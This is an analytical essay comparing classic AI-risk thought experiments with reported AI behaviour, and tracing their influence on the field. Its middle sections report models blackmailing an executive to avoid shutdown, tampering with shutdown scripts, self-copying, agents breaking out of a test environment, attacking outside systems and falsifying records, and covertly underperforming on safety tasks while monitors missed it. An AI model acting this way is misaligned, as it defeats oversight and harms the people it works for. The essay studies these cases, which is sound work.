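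The mugger raises the promised reward whenever Pascal names a smaller probability, until Pascal hands over his wallet for a promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. An expected-utility maximiser can be exploited in the same way unless its utilities are limited or its probabilities shrink as fast as the promises grow. Bostrom saw this as a reason to worry about giving a superintelligence a flawed method of making decisions.

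An argument about AI can take the same form. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to eight expected deaths, fewer than many ordinary dangers cause. Counting ten quadrillion people who might live in the future as well raises the figure to ten million. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from one in a trillion by reasoning about imaginary machines, so an argument that depends on such a chance deserves the same suspicion as the mugger.

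Most estimates in this debate are much higher than that. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* quotes a blogger who is a "rosy optimist" by the standards of people who have studied the subject, but whose probabilities still give a 2.6% chance of extinction from misaligned AI. The blogger finds this alarming and considers it a more likely cause of death than a car accident.

A sceptic can fairly reply that 2.6% is unreliable too. But suppose the sceptic gives Carlsmith's original reasoning only a one-in-ten chance of being roughly right, and thinks there is no danger if it is wrong. That still leaves a risk of about 0.5%, which is 40 million expected deaths among people alive today alone.

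## Comparing the thought experiments with real AI systems

Estimates like these should change as people see what real systems do. The thought experiment about a machine that takes over the Earth's resources to settle the Riemann hypothesis now has a real counterpart. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook credits the idea to Marvin Minsky, though LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* gives him only as a possible source. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found by working with the company's model Claude, and no catastrophe followed.

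### A request or a sole goal

Whether the imagined machine is behaving sensibly depends on why it wants the proof. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) discusses a version in which the AI exterminates humanity by turning the solar system into a computer. This makes sense for an AI that wants only the proof, but it is a blunder for one that took on the problem because it wants to do what people ask, since it kills the person who asked. Yudkowsky compares the blunder to putting on shoes before socks. An AI might still make it if it looked only a short way ahead or knew too little to foresee the result.

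Claude behaved much more like a machine fulfilling a request than one whose sole goal was to settle the Riemann hypothesis. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) describes Alpöge's method as judicious and patient prompting of an unreleased model. In another attempt at the hypothesis, Claude reached only a partial result. According to Anthropic, it then volunteered to write up its findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate them. Such a paper would have been of little use to a machine with that sole goal, whereas more computers would have helped it considerably.

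The two machines would also behave differently once they had a proof. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. One checker took less than half an hour, according to Sutherland (2026) in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The checkers ran on an inert copy in case the original files hid malicious code, so nobody had to trust Claude.

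At that point people were satisfied, but a machine that maximised the probability of having a correct proof would have kept building checkers, for the same reason that the machine with a million paperclips keeps recounting them.

### What the proof counts against

Two claims are easy to confuse. The first is that a machine whose only goal was to settle the hypothesis would consume the Earth's resources if it could. The second is that any system able to settle the hypothesis will have that as its only goal.

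The peaceful proof leaves the first claim untouched, because nobody built a machine with that sole goal.

The proof does count against the second claim, though not decisively. A machine with that sole goal might have found a proof on the computers it already had, or it might have been too weak to take any more. Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose that before November 2026 somebody gave the second claim a probability of 50%. They thought there was a 30% chance of a peaceful proof if the claim was true, and were certain that a proof would be peaceful if it was false. The standard rule for updating probabilities then gives:

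P(claim, given a peaceful proof) = (0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.15 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 23%

The result depends heavily on the 30% figure. Someone who expects a dangerous machine to behave well until it is sure of winning might use 90% instead, and would then lower the claim's probability only to 47%. That is consistent, but they can learn very little from good behaviour and need other evidence, such as how the model reaches its answers.

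Survivors can learn something from not having seen a machine of that kind try to cause a disaster and fail, even though nobody would be left to report a successful attempt. For example, the machine might have broken into a few data centres before somebody cut the power, and people would have noticed.

Few writers held such a strong form of the second claim. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows a machine that is brilliant at mathematics to have almost any goal, including a harmless one. But people who took the story as a description of what very capable AI would be like should change their minds.

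### The canary

Some of the people most worried about AI took the proof as bad news. Yudkowsky, whom Williams quotes, called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran some of the checks, had said in 2024 that an AI able to prove it "is not one I'd want to meet".

The proof came earlier than expected. Days beforehand, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050. One reply is that the problem must have been easier than people thought. Häggström quotes Nate Soares, who grants this but adds that radically better AI algorithms might also be easier to find than people think. Häggström himself fears that a system this good at mathematics may soon be good enough at AI research to start an intelligence explosion.

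This alarm is compatible with the calculation above. The paperclip argument needs a machine that is both extremely capable and single-minded. The proof is evidence that great ability is arriving sooner than expected and that it can arrive without a single overriding goal. It should make extreme capability seem more likely and single-mindedness less likely, so the estimate of overall risk could rise or fall.

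Williams argues that an AI able to solve the Riemann hypothesis might not closely resemble Bostrom's superintelligence, because the intelligence needed may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. A model that can solve the hardest problems in those fields might still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Blackmail at an imaginary company

Alpöge wasn't trying to provoke Claude, but other researchers have deliberately put models into situations where the thought experiments predict trouble. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In the best-known scenario, the model handles a company's email and has the goal of promoting American competitiveness. It reads emails showing that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and is having an affair.

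Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In Anthropic's variations of the scenario, the models behaved properly when they faced neither replacement nor a conflict between their goal and the company's plans, but either one alone could be enough to cause misconduct.

This is less like Russell's coffee robot than it seems. In a similar test described in the system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), the model read emails saying that its replacement would share its values and be more capable. A robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee should accept replacement by a better one, since more coffee would get delivered. Claude Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs. It may have valued its own survival or not believed the emails. It may also have been completing a familiar kind of story, since a threatened machine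 and a secret affair in the same inbox strongly suggest that blackmail will follow.

Some of the models in the study wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway, so a model that understands what is wrong will not necessarily behave well. But Anthropic had designed the scenarios to leave few other options, and reported no known case of such behaviour in real use. The percentages therefore do not show how often an ordinary office assistant would do this.

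### Shutting down in the middle of a task

A test by Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, comes closer to Russell's model. In the test, an AI model works through simple mathematics problems. Partway through, it receives a warning that the computer will shut down when it asks for the next problem. It can let this happen or tamper with the script that carries out the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still tampered with the script in seven of 100.

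Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, offered a more mundane explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The model had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it couldn't do both. When they reran the test with instructions that clearly gave the shutdown priority, even if the problems remained unfinished, the model stopped resisting.

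That result counts against the idea that these models wanted to survive for its own sake, and against a literal coffee robot. A machine whose fixed goal was to finish the problems would have tampered with the script however clearly the instructions forbade it. The result fits a machine that was trying to follow its instructions but misjudged which one mattered more. An engineer can fix that by writing better instructions, but the fix depends on someone remembering to include them.

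Palisade's researchers didn't accept that ambiguous instructions explained everything. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish report that Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes sabotaged the shutdown even when explicitly told not to interfere. In some versions of the test, the rate reached 97%. The models also resisted more when told that they would never run again. This increase is hard to explain as confusion about the two instructions, because the added sentence changes neither of them. It doesn't establish that the models wished to survive either, since the sentence may only have made the scene more dramatic.

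### Means that nobody asked for

Instrumental convergence also predicts that systems will acquire resources and abilities not specified in their tasks. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a set of tasks called InstrumentalEval. The researchers expected more of this behaviour from models like OpenAI's o1, which developers train directly to reach correct results, than from models trained mainly on human ratings. In their first experiments, they found cases where a model given the task of making money copied itself.

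Money-making is close to the best possible case for the theory, since a business with two workers can often earn more than a business with one. The comparison between types of training is useful because it concerns which goals training produces, a premise the theorems leave open. However, o1 differs from the other models in more than its training, and describing self-copying in a short test doesn't show that a model would do the work of spreading to other computers.

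An incident at OpenAI in 2026 is much stronger evidence. The company was testing agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, and some tasks were accidentally impossible to solve legitimately. According to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, more than 1,200 agents set up an unauthorised message board to coordinate their cheating. Hundreds of them broke out of their test environment. They took over outside cloud computers, attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and falsified the records of what they had done.

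Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the investigation, was struck by how general many of the agents' efforts were. They worked hard to get better internet access without a specific plan for using it, on the grounds that it was "a generic capability that might be helpful for the collective". Their instructions didn't ask for any of this. The behavior is very close to what Omohundro predicted in 2007 for his chess robot.

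In one departure from the prediction, some agents gave up their own environments to pass information to others. A survival instinct would have prevented this, but it makes sense if staying running is only a means to finishing a task and another agent can finish it. The incident therefore supports the careful version of instrumental convergence better than the popular version, in which machines fear death. The agents were also pursuing the modest goal of passing an evaluation, and nothing in the investigation suggests that they would have kept acquiring computers after they passed.

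### Cheating and slacking

Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to compare models' behaviour. Across 25 scenarios, these models cheated on their tasks in the following shares of runs:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

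Cheating resembles a mild form of the reward tampering expected from AIXI-like agents. The three models at the top of the table cheat least even though they are among the most capable available, so intelligence alone does not explain cheating. Two of Google's models differ almost eightfold in how often they cheat. How developers train a model evidently matters a great deal, which is a problem for any forecast that treats all capable systems as alike.

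The absolute numbers are less reassuring, since a rate of 0.8% would mean 8,000 cases of cheating in a million similarly tempting tasks. The table also covers only one kind of misconduct, and a model that rarely cheats on these tasks could still behave badly in other ways.

OpenAI found a different problem in a related model, GPT-6 Astra. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, presented as research on either AI safety or AI capabilities. GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items in the capabilities version and about 10% in the safety version, without disclosing that it was holding back. Automated monitors mostly missed the underperformance. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap between the two versions.

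Someone who believes in deceptive alignment could have predicted that result, because a system protecting a hidden goal would have good reason to do poor work on research that might expose it. But the apparent motive was almost the reverse of the one imagined, since OpenAI found that the drop went along with ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them.

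Better explanations of why the research is worthwhile might help with a model that has moral objections, but they wouldn't help with one that has a secret plan. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI hasn't found the exact cause, so either motive is still possible.

### Models that suspect a test

All these experiments assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) examined how well models can tell the difference. The researchers collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to sort them. Given one from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the first as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. The figure for a human comparison group was 92%. Both did better on transcripts of agents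 at work, the subject of most of the thought experiments, than on transcripts of conversations.

In Anthropic's blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it stated that it believed the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was in a test. These beliefs were not randomly assigned, though, so whatever made the model suspicious in some runs might also have made it cautious. Schoen and colleagues addressed this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) by altering the models' written reasoning. Covert misbehaviour fell when the reasoning included the thought that the situation was a test, and rose when they removed that thought.

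A model can therefore misbehave rarely in testing but often in real use. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model suspects a test in 90% of test runs, and that it misbehaves 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 40% of the time when it doesn't. Testers would measure a misbehavior rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%. If the model never suspected a test in real use, the rate there would be 40%.

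A model that recognises a contrived scene may also treat it as fiction and play the part of a dangerous AI because that makes a better story. Since suspicion can bias results in either direction, researchers can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The ExploitGym results avoid some of this difficulty because the agents knew they were in an evaluation and the computers they attacked were real.

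### Models that have read the stories

Language models learn from enormous collections of text, including many of the works discussed in earlier sections. A model trained on stories about coffee robots and paperclip maximisers learns that AIs are expected to resist being switched off. Alex Turner, who worked on the power-seeking theorems, warned in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) that writing about dangerous AI may teach models to behave in the ways it describes.

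Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training language models on text that varied in how much it discussed AI behaving well or badly. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more likely to choose misaligned actions, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Training the models afterwards to be helpful assistants weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

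So the stories can influence behaviour, but it is much harder to say how much of the blackmail or sabotage in large commercial models comes from them. Those models go through far more reinforcement learning, and nobody has trained a matching pair with and without the stories. The stories also don't easily explain why OpenAI's gap on safety research grew during reinforcement learning.

Even the possibility that training text influenced a model's behavior makes a successful prediction weaker evidence for the theory behind it. Suppose a theory of shutdown resistance has a 50% chance of being right and, if it is right, a certain test has a 90% chance of finding resistance. If the theory is wrong, a model that has never read about such behavior might still have a 10% chance of resisting. Seeing resistance would then raise the theory's probability to 90%. But a model that has read about rebellious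 machines might have a 60% chance of resisting even if the theory is wrong, in which case seeing resistance would raise the theory's probability only to 60%. These numbers are invented, but the evidence would be weaker in the second case for any reasonable choice of numbers.

A model that copies a fictional villain can still do damage if it has access to real computers. But the remedy depends on the cause, because developers can respond to imitation by filtering or adding to the training text, whereas instrumental reasoning would presumably return in any system capable enough to work it out for itself.

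### What the imagined designs missed

Many early writers expected the main difficulty to be writing human values down in a form a machine could use. Language models learned broadly about those values from text. They can usually infer what a person meant by a badly worded request, and they can explain why it would be wrong to turn the solar system into a computer.

This is a real but limited failure of foresight. Bostrom supposed only that understanding people might not motivate a superintelligence, not that it would fail to understand them. The blackmail study is a small-scale example. The older stories misjudged which part of the problem would be hard. Developers got models to understand people with almost no extra effort, but they still struggle to make models act on that understanding reliably.

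The designs also give each machine one fixed goal, whereas real models' behaviour depends so much on wording that one extra sentence reduced o3's sabotage from 79% of runs to 7%. Describing this behaviour as a fixed goal of doing what the instructions seem to require predicts very little unless one knows the instructions. Hardly anyone imagined a model that would quietly do bad work because it disapproved of the task.

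Most of the imagined machines worked alone, but over a thousand ExploitGym agents shared information and helped each other. A safeguard that watches one agent at a time could easily miss a plan spread across hundreds. Drexler did imagine a collection of AI services, but he hoped they would check each other's work.

Finally, the thought experiments tend to begin with a machine that nobody can stop. Real systems began to cheat, threaten people and break out of test environments while people could still catch them, study the records and retrain them. Carlsmith had expected smaller accidents to provide this kind of warning. How long people can keep catching such behavior depends partly on the monitors, which missed most of what they were meant to detect in OpenAI's study.

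## How hypothetical designs shaped thinking about existential risk

Hypothetical AI designs influenced which dangers people studied, what donors funded and what newspapers printed long before any AI agent broke out of a test environment. This influence is easy to overstate, because two people can come to the same worry independently. The best evidence of it is a citation or a person's own account of what changed their mind.

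### From Good to the extinction statement

Good and Minsky wrote little about the danger, and hardly any AI researchers took up the subject for decades. Both men advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a computer resists being switched off. The film came out in 1968, more than thirty years before the subject had its own research institute.

Yudkowsky discussed the Riemann machine in 2001, and in 2008 he used Good's idea of an intelligence explosion in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited. A year later, the third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook discussed Good's explosion, Omohundro's chess robot, Minsky's machine and Yudkowsky's work on friendly AI. The thought experiments had reached ordinary computer science courses before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made them famous in 2014.

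Bostrom joined these parts into one argument. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell turned the argument into a criticism of AI research itself, which defined success as achieving whatever fixed goal people had specified. He compared this to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Russell also imagined a robot that suffocates everybody by the method it uses to remove acid from the oceans. The ethicist David Leslie, who reviewed the book for *Nature*, struggled to find any intelligence in such a machine, a complaint much like Müller and Cannon's.

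The usual case for a rogue AI still draws on ideas published before ChatGPT. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) summarises that case using Russell's Midas analogy, the instrumental goals described by Omohundro and Bostrom, and Good's idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence.

It is harder to show that the thought experiments led to the 2023 extinction statement. The statement, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living AI scientists, signed it. But it contains no argument and mentions no hypothetical AI design, so signing it doesn't show what persuaded each signer.

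Some researchers came to the subject by another route. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canadian parliamentarians that Hinton's online lectures convinced him in 2012 that deep learning might produce superintelligence within a few decades. He went to study under Bengio, hoping the experts had good reasons not to worry about extinction, and found that nobody was really thinking about it. For most of his time in the field, the topic was taboo. The books evidently had much less influence on the people building neural networks than on philosophers.

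### One machine with one goal

Swoboda and colleagues describe two routes to extinction, one through accidents and misuse and the other through an AI that pursues its own goals. The second is more prominent in the literature. In their summary, it involves a single AI that improves itself, resists correction and outwits everybody, which is the same design as the paperclip maximiser but without the specific goal of making paperclips.

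The single-agent scenario is probably prominent partly because an agent with a fixed goal is easy to reason about. Anyone can work out what a stamp-collecting AI would do, but predicting what a hundred AI systems, three governments and a dozen companies would do requires a good deal of evidence about each.

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would give to people, including easier ways to create dangerous technologies. He thinks the focus on a rogue machine has done harm, because many people find one implausible and so mistakenly dismiss the whole risk. A system can be dangerous without having goals of its own. Swoboda and colleagues mention one, designed to find medicines, that researchers repurposed to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons.

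The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related complaint about gradual dangers in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, which contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover, with an "accumulative" one, in which manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption slowly weaken society until it can't survive a shock. As an invented example, if a healthy society faces ten serious shocks in a century, each with a 1% chance of causing collapse, the total risk is about 10%. Even if no AI plans a catastrophe, the damage from AI could raise the chance for each shock to 10%, which would raise the total to about 65%.

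Kasirzadeh's scenario deserves more study than it has had, but it is no better supported as a forecast than Bostrom's. Both are thought experiments, and Kasirzadeh's has more components. Somebody still has to show that the damage would be so severe and the collapse permanent.

Definitions of existential risk can also exclude some dangers. Swoboda and colleagues propose that the term should primarily mean extinction, because most people in the AI debate already use it that way. Discussions of existential risk would then mostly leave out a permanent dictatorship run with obedient AI, which clearly counts under Bostrom's 2002 definition.

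### Paying for the mathematics of ideal agents

MIRI published its first research agenda in 2014. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* includes sections on decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. Logical uncertainty concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims one hasn't yet proved or refuted. Vingean reflection concerns how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. Both problems come from asking what a mathematically ideal self-improving machine would do.

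Donors funded this work, sometimes with little confidence in it. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research, and awarded it $3.75 million the next year. It also gave about $5.5 million in 2016 to help start Russell's centre at Berkeley, which studied how machines could learn what people want. The thought experiments therefore led donors to fund research on idealised agents, but mainly through one small institute and alongside other approaches.

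The computer scientist Michael Littman thought such work was premature. In a 2015 interview quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), he compared proposing specific safety mechanisms to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. He had no objection to raising awareness or exploring possibilities. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that the AI safety community had published plenty of research without a superintelligence to experiment on. Their reply shows that the research was possible, but it doesn't address Littman's doubt that it would be useful.

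Littman was right about much of this. Little of the mathematics of ideal agents has affected how companies train their models. It did identify problems that still matter, such as an agent that accepts shutdown but builds machines that don't, though identifying problems is closer to the exploration that Littman approved of.

### Towards the systems that existed

In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher who later led alignment at OpenAI, proposed working on what he called "prosaic" AI. He thought developers might reach human-level AI by scaling up the techniques they already had, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Safety researchers could then start by experimenting with those techniques. Some of their work would be wasted if he was wrong, but otherwise they would have years of practice on the right kind of system.

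The same year, Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which takes most of its examples from an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, or disable its own vision so that it sees no mess. Researchers still used thought experiments, but they now imagined a machine that a laboratory could nearly build, and they could reproduce its faults in small simulations.

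Christiano also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Companies adopted it widely, partly because it improved their products. According to the wiki page *Agent foundations*, MIRI started a separate agenda on machine learning at about this time, but dropped it when the researchers leading it, including Jessica Taylor, left.

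### From theorems to a public campaign

MIRI changed course more than once after that. Its *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* announced that MIRI would look for less confused ways of thinking about AI and keep most of its results private. The new themes, according to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), included "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", and the older programmes continued alongside them. In January 2021 MIRI's home page still described its work as "foundational mathematical research".

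In April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" because humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem. A critical Lawfare article on the case for doom opens with this post. In 2024 MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority. It had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gives the aim as persuading major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

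MIRI's essay *The Problem* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, both from 2025, present the case for existential risk from AI to the public. In the essay, MIRI puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

The essay largely abandons the idea that people will ask for the wrong thing. MIRI argues that developers can't yet give a superintelligence any chosen goal, even a bad one, because they grow a model by training it and never write its goals themselves. Natural selection similarly favoured people who left more descendants, but people came to like sugar and fat, and later invented junk food. On this view, asking for paperclips won't produce a paperclip maximiser, but training may produce a machine that pursues something equally useless to people.

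The single-minded agent still appears in MIRI's arguments. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, and cites the chess program Stockfish as a machine that nothing can distract from winning. Stockfish is a poor guide to language models, because one extra sentence of instructions can change their behaviour a great deal. MIRI could reply that later systems will be more persistent because customers want that. This is plausible, but persistently carrying out a customer's instructions is different from pursuing a goal of one's own.

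In the comments on *The Problem*, critics who work on AI safety objected that the essay relies on a very fast rise to superintelligence. One of them thought three years with roughly human-level AI would make a takeover about a third as likely, because people could use those systems for safety research.

A defender answered with a story about raising a dragon. Even if the dragon grows up over a decade, what people learn from it as a baby must still hold when it can burn down the city. The defender supposed that two dozen things change between the safe stage and the dangerous one, and that people notice early signs of twelve, correctly imagine another six, and miss the last six.

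If each of the six that they miss has a 10% chance of being fatal, the chance of disaster is about 47%, but at 1% each it is about 6%. A critic made a similar point by observing that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Neither the dragon example nor the machine example shows how likely each miss is to be fatal.

The book has influenced some people, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he recalls arguing in a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025 that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone. In autumn 2026 a colleague gave him the book, which he read within 24 hours and found better than he had expected. He now thinks his earlier objections were the kind that make specialists roll their eyes, though he remains very uncertain about the size of the risk.

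Events also played a part. Gowers mentions the disturbing details of the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Tsimerman's decision to leave mathematical research for AI safety just after winning a Fields Medal. Tsimerman has founded an institute for mathematicians who want to help, so theory may soon attract more people again. Gowers calculates that reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives on average. Tsimerman thinks a treaty to slow AI down would probably achieve much more.

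### Training and paperclips in 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everybody within a decade above 10%, as Tom's Hardware reported in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Christiano, who had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and be made safe, now warned of losing control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

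Several news outlets used Bostrom's paperclip machine to explain how AI could wipe out humanity. IFLScience put it in a headline, *How A Super-Intelligent AI Designed To Make Paperclips Could End Up Killing* (2026). The German broadcaster n-tv ran Stoppel's *Wie könnte eine Super-KI die Menschheit auslöschen?* (2026) under a line that means "Fate as a paperclip". The Associated Press's *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) mentions paper clip factories in its first sentence, after an engineered disease and a nuclear war. It also quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, who calls the arguments "sci-fi".

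That charge is easier to make against the paperclip thought experiment than against Christiano's lectures in Toronto that November. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores and doesn't teach them to help people, so they learn to game the grading. His example came from a test of Claude by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in the way, it hid the evidence, created a second identity to argue that the request was reasonable, and broke into the maintainer's email.

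The motive here comes from how developers train models and can be investigated, whereas the paperclip maximiser's motive is stipulated. But the rest of Christiano's argument depends on a machine that doesn't exist. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems are in charge and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen opposing the US military. The GitHub agent was far from having that power. Christiano relies on a forecast that AI systems will gain it. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he supports this forecast with recent progress, including hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month.

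The estimates that people quoted that autumn differ in what they cover:

| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | 10 years | more than 10% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | 1 year | about 10% |
| Christiano | AI takeover, with development at full speed | 3 years | about 50% |

Christiano's larger figure assumes that nobody slows down, which is why it exceeds the 27% that a 10% annual risk would produce over three years. A constant annual risk of 21% would produce the larger figure, and in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the one-year risk at full speed at "significantly more than" 10%. He has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen. Hubinger's figure is for extinction, which a takeover might not cause, although Christiano thinks a takeover would be reasonably likely to kill many people.

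### Popular dismissals

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct three popular reasons for setting existential risk aside and find all three inadequate. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the subject, but readers can check their reasoning.

One complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, such as bias and misinformation. The evidence for this is thin. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the complaint predicts. Investment in AI did soar while people were discussing extinction, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the discussion. This answers the complaint about public policy fairly well, but it doesn't address Kasirzadeh's and Nielsen's concern about which existential dangers get attention.

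One objection is that the real problem is human weakness, so sensible rules against recklessness and misuse would be enough. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every careless decision counts as weakness, the claim is true of all technology and gives no guidance. Finding out which weaknesses matter most requires studying the extreme scenarios.

The third argument against existential risk from AI is that people will have many chances to stop it. Steven Pinker advised against building a doomsday computer, and Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence would foresee this and copy itself elsewhere, gain access to weapons by hacking, or make itself too costly to switch off.

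In this reply, I think they infer too quickly from the definition of superintelligence that some winning move exists. The stamp collector's third premise has the same gap. Their reply about earlier chances is stronger. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined. Christiano adds that stopping late may not work because the laboratories' security is weak. If they paused with a dangerous model almost finished, a rival could steal the methods and carry on.

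### Narrowness and resilience

Better criticisms concern how the field works. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that a small and unrepresentative group had built the study of existential risk around its own hopes for a technological future. In that group's view, it would be a catastrophe if humanity survived but never developed advanced technology, a judgement that most people have never had a chance to accept or reject. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study human extinction separately from what would make a good future, use a wider range of methods, and give the public more say.

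A conditional claim about AIXI is true or false regardless of who holds it. Who holds a view matters much more for forecasts, because they rest on judgement, and Carlsmith admitted that most of the people consulted in such discussions were already worried. The makeup of the field also affects which machines people imagine. A field with more historians or political scientists might have spent less time on a lone maximiser and more on how institutions fail.

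Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a more recent case for looking at institutions in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They expect changes in people and organisations to set the pace of AI's effects. They consider societal resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

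Resilience would help against misuse, the accumulating harms Kasirzadeh describes, and a clumsy takeover attempt. It would help least against the machine in the original thought experiments, which is assumed to be unstoppable. How to divide spending between resilience and preventing such a machine from being built therefore depends partly on how likely one thinks that machine is.
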